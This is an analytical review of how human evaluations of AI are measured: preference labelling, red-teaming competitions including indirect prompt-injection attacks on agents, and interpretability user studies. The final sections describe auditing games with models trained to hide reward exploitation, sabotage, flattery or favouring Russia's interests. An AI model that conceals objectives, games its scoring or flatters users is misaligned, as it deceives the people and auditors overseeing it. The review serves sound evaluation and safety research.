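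People's preferences can depend on the order in which options appear. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. The effect is much smaller when the options differ. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people rank four AI models shown in random positions. People ranked the model in the last position first 28.6% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Shuffling the answers stops the order effect from favouring a particular model, but the effect still adds noise.

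In the same experiment, each additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Some of this is probably a sensible preference, because longer answers often contain more useful information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in their ratings. A developer who removed the whole effect of length would also remove these real preferences.

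**Forced choice.** *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) warns that people without a strong opinion may still say that one answer is marginally better. A tie option shows how much disagreement comes from such weak preferences. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared 209 pairs of answers and could call a pair equal. With ties partly set aside, the groups gave the same verdict on 77% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 6.5%. Without a tie option, 77% agreement would mean opposite verdicts on the other 23%.

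Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people pairs of short routes in a driving game with known rewards. One route might collect more coins while the other made better progress towards the goal. Training people to judge by one of these standards brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only in some settings. The training stopped working when people had to apply it to a new game, possibly because the task was too tiring.

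Routes in a game are very different from chatbot answers, and there is less evidence on answers. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content when the wording changed slightly, but this was not a controlled experiment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls designing labelling interfaces more of an art than a science. Researchers could get better evidence fairly easily by randomly assigning raters to different instructions and comparing their labels.

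### PRISM and Community Alignment

Many public datasets do not show who gave each rating. HH, for example, has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people but no way to match each comparison to a person. Two newer datasets include this information.

PRISM, collected in late 2023, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They described their background and what they wanted from an AI, then talked to some of 21 models and rated the answers. Each person wrote their own prompts, so two people who gave different ratings were usually judging different answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in this dataset, which allows direct comparisons between people.

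Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, with most people near the middle. The 21 models they tested almost always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. When one model gave four answers to a question, the set included a traditional answer only about 15% of the time. Asking it for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

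High agreement between raters can be misleading. If all the answers on offer express the same values, raters will choose between them on clarity or length, and may agree quite well. A rater who wanted a religious answer to a question about grief can't show that preference if none of the answers is religious. Community Alignment deals with this by asking for varied answers from the start.

PRISM also shows that stated priorities are a poor guide to ratings. Chen and colleagues reanalysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 of its participants. People who said they valued a quality such as factuality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measures of that quality. Those measures may have been too crude to capture what people meant. Specific requests, such as asking for shorter answers,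 were more informative.

### Averaging or modelling disagreement

Most developers train one reward model on everyone's choices, which in effect averages them. The best argument for this is that individual preferences are hard to learn. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, so an estimate of how often that person prefers the longer answer has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that people did differ consistently, especially in how much they favoured longer answers. But using personal information improved accuracy in predicting new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved it by 1.11.

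In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. Participants chose the first answer of a model trained on their own past ratings 31.8% of the time, and that of a model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time. The untrained model got 22.0%, and a model that was only told about the user got 17.7%. Most of the gain over the untrained model came from the pooled data. The experiment used fairly small models, and the model that was only told about the user may have done badly largely because its answers were shorter.

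Averaging can disadvantage a minority when people want incompatible things. Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers to medical questions and 40% prefer detailed ones. The reward model will give brief answers a slightly higher score, and a language model trained hard enough on that score will nearly always be brief. The minority will then almost never get detailed answers, instead of getting them 40% of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups in this way.

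Averaging also preserves habits that most raters share. In PRISM-X, both models trained on preferences, including the personalised one, were more sycophantic than the one without that training, and people rated sycophantic answers higher even after adjusting for length. Modelling each person separately would therefore not help with this.

One alternative is to train a reward model for each group of people, but the groups are hard to choose. Demographic categories explained less than a third of the variation in the chatbot safety ratings described earlier. Another alternative is to predict the whole distribution of opinions, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models that give each answer an average score and a spread. With the spread, a developer can tell a divisive answer from a mediocre one, and could have the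 model ask users what they want when opinions are split.

These methods face the original problem, because labels can vary through mistakes as easily as through differences in values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining variation in how good people think each answer is. Filtering is reasonable when a rater contradicts herself. But the paper's example of real disagreement is two people who prefer the same answer by different margins, and a rule that kept only such cases would discard the labels of anyone who sincerely preferred the other answer.

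A developer could estimate how much of the disagreement between raters reflects real differences in preference by showing the same raters a few hundred of their comparisons again a week or two later. With 300 repeats spread across many people, the estimate of self-agreement would be accurate to within about five percentage points. If raters contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict one another, clearer instructions or a tie option will probably help more than a model of diverse values. If they are much more consistent with themselves, averaging is hiding real differences, and it is worth paying for enough ratings to learn which raters prefer what.

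## Red-teaming with human testers

In preference labelling, people judge answers that a developer gives them. In red-teaming, people also write the prompts, because their job is to make the model behave harmfully. Researchers usually summarise the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that raters count as successful. This rate depends on which testers took part, which harmful topics they tried, and which raters judged the attempts. The testers, topics and raters are all samples, and each adds error to the rate.

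Suppose success rates vary between testers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and between topics with one of 15, and raters' strictness shifts the rate with one of 10. If 50 testers try ten topics and three raters judge everything, the variance of the overall rate is:

0.20² / 50 + 0.15² / 10 + 0.10² / 3 ≈ 0.0064

The standard error is about 8 percentage points, even if testers make so many attempts that luck averages out. Recruiting 500 testers instead of 50 would reduce it only to 7.5 points, while using 20 raters instead of three would reduce it to 6.

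### Testers, time and pay

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the testing procedure and scoring rule as well as the model. Procedures vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. Some organisers required no expertise, while others recruited licensed professionals. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed payments, prizes and appeals to help make AI safe.

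Time matters because it allows more attempts, and each attempt is another chance to succeed. A tester with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about an 87% chance in 200. An organiser could truthfully report 1%, 10% or 87% for the same person and the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of two automated attacks. The attack with an 89% success rate got 392 tries at each harmful request, while the attack with a 31% success rate got one.

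Testers paid a fixed amount per conversation have a reason to finish quickly, while those competing for a prize have a reason to keep repeating whatever works. Testers' relationship to the organiser also matters. According to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), gig workers paid per task often start with less expertise. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that employees who test their own company's models may not be able to refuse, and may have little training in languages, law or ethics.

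Instructions may matter as well. Feffer and colleagues gave an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions adapted from five real exercises. The attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Only certain templates included examples, so other features of those templates could explain the difference. Human testers may also respond differently from the AI attacker.

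### Anthropic's 38,961 attempts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them through MTurk, and randomly assigned them to models that differed in size and safety training. The workers did not know which model they had. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so they had twice as many chances as an ordinary user to get a harmful one. They made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful.

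The 38,961 attempts average about 120 per worker. If two attempts by the same worker have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect described earlier is 1 + 119 × 0.1, or about 13, and the full set contains about as much information as 3,000 independent attempts.

This is still too optimistic, because it assumes that everyone made the same number of attempts. About 50 workers actually made about 80% of them, or more than 600 each. With such an uneven split, the design effect rises to about 50, and the attempts are worth only about 760 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on a 35% success rate would be about 3.4 percentage points, not the half a point that 38,961 independent attempts would give. Calculating each worker's success rate first and then averaging across workers would recover much of the lost precision, bringing the equivalent back to about 2,550. (The correlation of 0.1 is an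 assumption, but Ganguli and colleagues did find that some workers were much more effective than others.)

The payment scheme probably contributed to the uneven split. MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a prompt with a few words changed. Ganguli and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data with a separate baseline for each worker, and their main comparisons between models held up. Random assignment also protects those comparisons. Even with both steps, the 35% is not an estimate of how often other people would succeed.

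The result of one of the main comparisons depended on which measure was used. Larger models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to attack according to an automated harmlessness score, but the testers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. These models had been trained to score well with the same kind of program that produced the automated score, so the trend may partly reflect larger models being better at scoring well.

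### Which topics testers try

To encourage creativity, Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose their own topics. No worker tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models were trained partly on code. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the dataset.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, instead used a program to generate each tester's instructions by randomly combining a rule to break, a type of use and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. The team paid testers for their time so that they had no reason to rush, and the 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations. In a sample of these, 25% fell into a cluster about gender and racial bias, compared with 4% of a sample from Anthropic's exercise and 1% of one from a public exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON. An overall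 success rate is an average over topics, so these exercises could give very different rates for the same model.

None of the three exercises closely resembled what went wrong for ordinary users. About 30% of the conversations that users of a real system had flagged as bad were in a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with at most 1.3% in each exercise. Some of those flags were presumably for unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones, and testers are supposed to look for problems that ordinary users rarely meet. Still, none of these success rates measures the chance that a typical conversation goes wrong.

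### Who decides what counts as success

Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful". When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks on a five-point scale, the kappa for agreement among the reviewers and the original testers was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and then leaving out the original testers raised it to 0.55. The second increase suggests that people judge their own attacks a little differently than others do.

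*STAR* tested whether raters' identity affects their ratings. When a tester tried to get hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group said the model broke the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for other raters is 30% in the paper's text and 39% in its results table. Even the 39% looks wrong, because the table gives 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes, and a combined rate cannot be lower than both. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% compared with 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% compared with 41%). The significance test seems to treat ratings as independent, although 286 people supplied all of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.01 suggests.

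Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members and half from other people, and the success rates of the two halves did not differ significantly.

Clearer rules would remove some disagreement among raters. *STAR*'s raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and about whether a tester who tricked the model was to blame for its reply. If two raters were at least two steps apart on the four-step scale, a third read their reasons and gave a separate rating. This process produced thoughtful explanations, but agreement among raters was only 0.50 (Krippendorff's alpha).

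Researchers who replace human graders with software still have to decide what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 replies from two models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With one grader, Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable (4.4% compared with 1.9%), and with another, Llama 3 did (7.7% compared with 3.5%). One of the researchers also labeled replies, and those labels showed little difference between the models. The team reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

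Some judgments also need specialist knowledge. A programmer can tell whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers could judge instructions for making weapons or drugs. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals and fact-checkers rate conversations in their fields.

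There is less evidence on whether experts are better testers. Anthropic's staff found attacks that 324 crowdworkers missed, but the staff also knew the models well and, unlike the crowdworkers, were not paid a few dollars per conversation. A fair experiment would give experts and crowdworkers the same models, topics and time, and have one panel judge all the conversations without knowing who wrote the prompts.

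### Public competitions

Prize competitions attract more motivated testers. In the spring of 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran one with a $171,800 prize pool, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session.

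The success rate in a second competition was similarly ambiguous. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successes by 464 people competing for $40,000. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Participants saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit, so the 12.8% figure leaves out many obvious failures.

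To make the 13 models comparable, the organisers hid their names and shuffled their order, so testers could not attack the well-known ones more often. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences between testers are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Smaller differences are less certain. For tasks in which an agent used software tools, the paper reports a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is that narrow because it was calculated as if roughly 90,000 attempts were independent. If 464 people had each made the same number of those attempts, and the correlation between one person's attempts were 0.1, the interval would be about four and a half times as wide.

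A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate effect on the results, as the organisers acknowledge. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that person, several models would have looked safer.

They also describe their success rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see more of each conversation than a real attacker could. This bound is reasonable for attackers who see less, but not for attackers with more skill or time. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout the competition, so there would probably have been more in a longer one.

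Counting people instead of attempts avoids some of these problems, because one prolific person cannot dominate the figure. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day competition with 11 challenges, run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. About 98% of the 217 active participants solved the introductory challenge, and about 34% solved the last one. Such figures still depend on who counts as a participant, since only about 15% of the 504 people who registered solved the last challenge.

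### When nobody succeeds

Suppose a developer reports that 180 testers independently tried to break a safeguard and none succeeded. If a share p of all such testers could succeed, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/180, or 1.7%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.7% of such testers would succeed. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit for any reasonably large sample with no successes. Kaur traces the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

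The upper limit on the share of people who can break the safeguard is 1.7%, however many attempts each person made. Dividing three by the total number of attempts can give too low a limit on the success rate per attempt. If each person made 50 attempts, for a total of 9,000, the result would be 0.03%. But the data are compatible with 1.7% of people being able to break the safeguard on 30% of their attempts, which would make the average success rate 0.5%, 15 times that limit. More attempts per person do strengthen the claim, because it then covers people who try harder.

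A limit of 1.7% is not very reassuring if many people will try, because it allows for up to 170 successes among 10,000 similar attackers. The calculation also assumes that the testers are a random sample of the attackers the developer is worried about, and that they work separately. If the 180 people had worked in 30 teams of six, the developer would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 10% of teams.

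It also matters whether the testers would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign with a 90% chance of breaking a dangerous model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the chance of breaking an acceptable model were 85% instead, with the other figure unchanged, the odds would fall only by a factor of 1.5. A developer could check its testers' ability by secretly giving some of them a model with a known weakness and seeing how many find it.

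### Finding flaws and estimating rates

Many organisers of red-teaming exercises want to find and fix flaws rather than estimate anything, and one real failure is enough to show that a flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues strongly criticise how researchers compare success rates, but they exempt this kind of work, which they describe as an "existence proof". On this view, a red team doesn't need a random sample and can look where flaws seem most likely.

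The usual safeguards of an experiment can make red-teaming worse when the only goal is to find flaws. If 2% of the public and 40% of security specialists could find a particular flaw, twenty randomly chosen members of the public would have a 33% chance of finding it between them, while five specialists would have a 92% chance. A fixed plan would stop the specialists from following an unexpected lead. Sharing what they learn also helps them find flaws, although it would invalidate any estimate that assumes they work independently.

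However, developers rarely report only the flaws they found. Kaur observes that they publish safety evaluations in system cards and press releases as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Even Anthropic's 2022 exercise was meant to measure and reduce harmful outputs as well as discover them. A statement that testers succeeded in only 1% of attempts, or that the new model is safer than the old one, is an estimate. To interpret it, readers need to know how the organisers chose the testers and topics, how long people had, what they earned and who judged the results. Preregistration helps because organisers can change the headline figure severalfold if they decide afterwards whether to count attempts, submissions, sessions or people.

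The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the claim. A harmful output that other people can confirm is enough to show that a flaw exists, but showing that failures are rare requires a sample. A developer can investigate both claims by first letting specialists explore freely, then running a preregistered test with new testers, fixed time limits, randomly assigned topics and raters who do not know which model they are judging.

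Dziemian and colleagues did something similar with attacks instead of people. After the competition, they reran up to 2,679 successful attacks against every model, which removed differences in effort. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL. Many attacks failed when repeated against the model they had originally beaten, so some of the original successes were partly luck. Most of the attacks had first succeeded against weaker models, which favours the stronger ones in the comparison. Rerunning a fixed set also leaves out the attacks that new testers would invent.

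## Interpretability user studies: measuring whether explanations help

Red-teaming can show that a model misbehaves, but seldom why. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, for instance by highlighting the words that most influenced an answer. An explanation is useful for safety only if it helps somebody predict, correct or audit the model, and the direct way to find out whether it does is to test it on people.

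Few interpretability researchers test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a broad name for this research. Only 253 had phrases like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had run such a test.

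The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) found 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022, well above 128. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which tested explanations on users. By any of these figures, most new explanation methods are never tested on people.

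Researchers who do run user studies often generalize further than their evidence supports. Peters and Carman found that 88% of the 220 studies gave no reason for their sample size, and 68% drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general. Larger studies were no more likely to make these broad claims than smaller ones. The coding was strict, since a single unqualified sentence counted as a broad claim, but a reader who sees only that sentence will still be misled.

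### Three kinds of test

| What participants do | What it measures | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for a new input | Whether people have learned how the model behaves | The same examples with no explanation, and with a meaningless one |
| Decide whether to accept the model's advice | Whether people make better decisions and notice bad advice | People alone, the model alone, and people who see the advice without an explanation |
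| Search for a flaw that the researchers planted | Whether people can find a hidden problem | People searching without the explanation, and some models with no planted flaw |

The group without explanations is necessary because people learn a lot from examples alone. The group given meaningless explanations plays the same role as a group given a sham AI in an uplift trial. Any extra material on the screen may make people concentrate harder, and without this second group, researchers could mistake the effects of extra effort for understanding gained from the explanations.

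Prediction tests have two further problems. First, participants can predict the model's output without using the explanation. If a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, a participant who simply judges the review will match the model about 90% of the time. Researchers can prevent this by choosing reviews so that the model is wrong on half of them. Second, the explanation can give away the answer. If it shows that the word "dreadful" counted heavily against the film, participants can guess the output without understanding the model, so they should be asked to predict outputs that the explanation does not directly describe.

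### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided both problems in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They recruited 32 students to predict the outputs of two models, one that judged film reviews and one that guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them. In some tests the inputs were new, and in others they were edited versions of inputs the students had already seen.

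The study covered five explanation methods and reported 20 comparisons, by type of data and by type of test. Two were significant. A method called LIME, which estimates how much each feature pushed the output up or down, improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). Another, which shows a similar example from the training data, improved predictions about edited inputs by almost 10 points (p = 0.032). If no method helped at all, 20 independent tests would produce two or more significant results about 26% of the time. (The two sets of comparisons reuse the same answers, so this is only a rough guide.)

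The study is equally weak evidence that the other methods failed. It had about four people for each combination of method and data, and the 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimates. The students always saw the explanations second, so practice may have helped them.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave each person only one condition, which removes the practice problem, and added a meaningless explanation. They tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's classification. The meaningless heatmap highlighted whatever was visually striking and had nothing to do with the model. Of the 1,150 people who took part, the team analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios, or 30 per condition. Participants studied images along with the model's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on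 new images without any heatmap. These are the shares they got right after the last of three rounds:

| | Husky or wolf | Two plant families, from leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 79% | 59% |
| Meaningless heatmap | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| Six real heatmap methods | 68% to 84% | 80% to 86% | 54% to 63% |

In the husky scenario, the model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. The best heatmaps made this easy to see. Three methods significantly outperformed no explanation in this scenario and three did in the leaf scenario, but only one did in both.

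No method clearly helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature of that part matters. Highlighting a fox's ears is little help if the model distinguishes the two species by ear shape. With 30 people per group, an ordinary two-sided test has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, though there is no sign of one in the scores.

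Heatmap developers usually rely on automated measures of how faithfully a heatmap reflects the model's workings. In these experiments, those measures did not predict which heatmaps helped people.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answer in words, which are much easier to read than a heatmap but may not describe how it reached that answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations are useful anyway. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

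With explanations, the 28 volunteers became much more confident but not much more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the 700 predictions in each phase were independent, a difference of two percentage points would be less than one standard error. Hong and Roth write in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly on one of the seven kinds of variant and did not change on another.

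Hong and Roth also ran the test on two AI judges, whose accuracy rose by about 30 and 15 percentage points. The judges could decline to guess, so part of this gain probably came from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, an AI judge's prediction matched the person's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

This is a problem for researchers who use AI models as stand-ins for participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict another model's outputs and uses its improvement to approximate how useful the explanations are to people. It cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with human evaluations. That correlation may hold for some kinds of explanation, but Hong and Roth's judges would have greatly overstated the benefit to people.

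### Deciding with a model's help

People who can predict a model's output may still not use the model well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) investigated this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and only some participants could see its formula. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The two models made the same predictions on the apartments used for the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour came from how the team presented the model. Another group estimated the prices without a model.

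As the team expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. The team had also registered a hypothesis that these people would follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it improved accuracy, but it found no significant difference in the main comparison (p = 0.5).

The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. Both had one bedroom and more than one bathroom, and the model gave bathrooms so much weight that its price predictions were far too high. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the model less than people who could not. The team had not predicted a direction for this effect in the first experiment, but it registered one for the second, which used lower prices and 750 new participants, and found the same result.

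The most likely reason is that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the team added a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model.

The evidence on mistakes comes from thousands of people but only two apartments, one of which the team invented. It shows convincingly that transparency can make an error harder to notice, but two apartments are too few to estimate how often that happens.

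Whether explanations seem to help can also depend on how accurate the AI is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies where explanations improved decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy, even an uninformative explanation.

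Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

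On the beer reviews and the admission questions, the averages hid two opposite effects: explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did slightly better with explanations when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 admission questions, which is a small sample of mistakes.

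Studies should report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, especially when a person's job is to catch errors. Suppose an AI is right in 84% of cases, and its supervisor accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The final decisions are right 85% of the time. If explanations raise those acceptance rates to 95% and 60%, overall accuracy rises to 86%, but the supervisor lets through 50% more errors.

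### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what researchers say it does. Interpretability researchers usually want to know whether an explanation helps people understand or oversee a model, but they often measure something easier, such as participants' stated trust or their ability to predict the model's outputs. If that measure is a poor substitute, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't show whether the explanation helps.

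The studies above give reasons for doubt. The apartment experiments found that participants made better predictions but not better decisions. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared an easier proxy task with the decision task it stands in for. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. It explained its verdicts with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. In the other, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

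People who predicted the AI's answers tended to trust the similar meals more (58%) and prefer them (62%). People who made the real decision tended to trust the ingredient lists more (65%) and prefer them (63%). The gap in trust between the two experiments is more than three standard errors. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

People predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with either type of explanation, so that test did not distinguish between them. In the real task, when the AI's advice was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar meals and 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. Users of the real system trusted the ingredient lists more, so a designer who chose by asking them which explanation they trusted would have picked the one that made them worse at catching errors.

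Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people described their thoughts while doing the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had.

The study is less informative about whether explanations help at all. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% without them (p = 0.02), but only 19 people got advice without explanations. The test also appears to treat all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the p-value too small.

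Prediction tests are still an easy way to find out whether people learn anything about a model from an explanation. Researchers who use them should claim only that the explanation helps people predict outputs, and should test it on the real task before claiming that it improves oversight.

### Audits by a few expert teams

An audit for a planted flaw is much closer to real safety work, but few people are qualified to do one. For an auditing game in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had fuller access to the model than the fourth.

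Four teams are too few to show that the access made the difference. If access were irrelevant and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with less access. Fisher's exact test therefore gives p = 0.25, the lowest p-value possible with three teams in one group and one in the other. With equal groups, a significant result would have required at least eight teams, and with eight, all four with fuller access would have had to succeed and all four without it fail (p = 0.03).

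Other evidence, such as a record of how each team found its first clue, may give good reason to think that access helps, but the score of three to one adds little to it. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and all the teams examined the same model, so the game provides little evidence about other hidden objectives.

The game does show that skilled people can uncover a concealed objective of this kind, which was uncertain beforehand. Other auditors can also learn from a detailed account of the search which methods are worth trying.

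Auditors who know that a model has a flaw will keep looking until they find something, so an auditing game should also include models without one. Anthropic did this in a later exercise, in which one human auditor worked with an AI agent to decide which of five models were saboteurs. Three were saboteurs that had not been trained to hide it, and two were normal models. Even a perfect score would be modest evidence, because an auditor who knew that there were three saboteurs would have a one-in-ten chance of identifying them all by guessing.

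### Replacing the auditors with AI

An AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which human teams cannot do. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent uncovered a hidden goal in a challenge previously set for human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 audits per set. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

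With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having a second AI model write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

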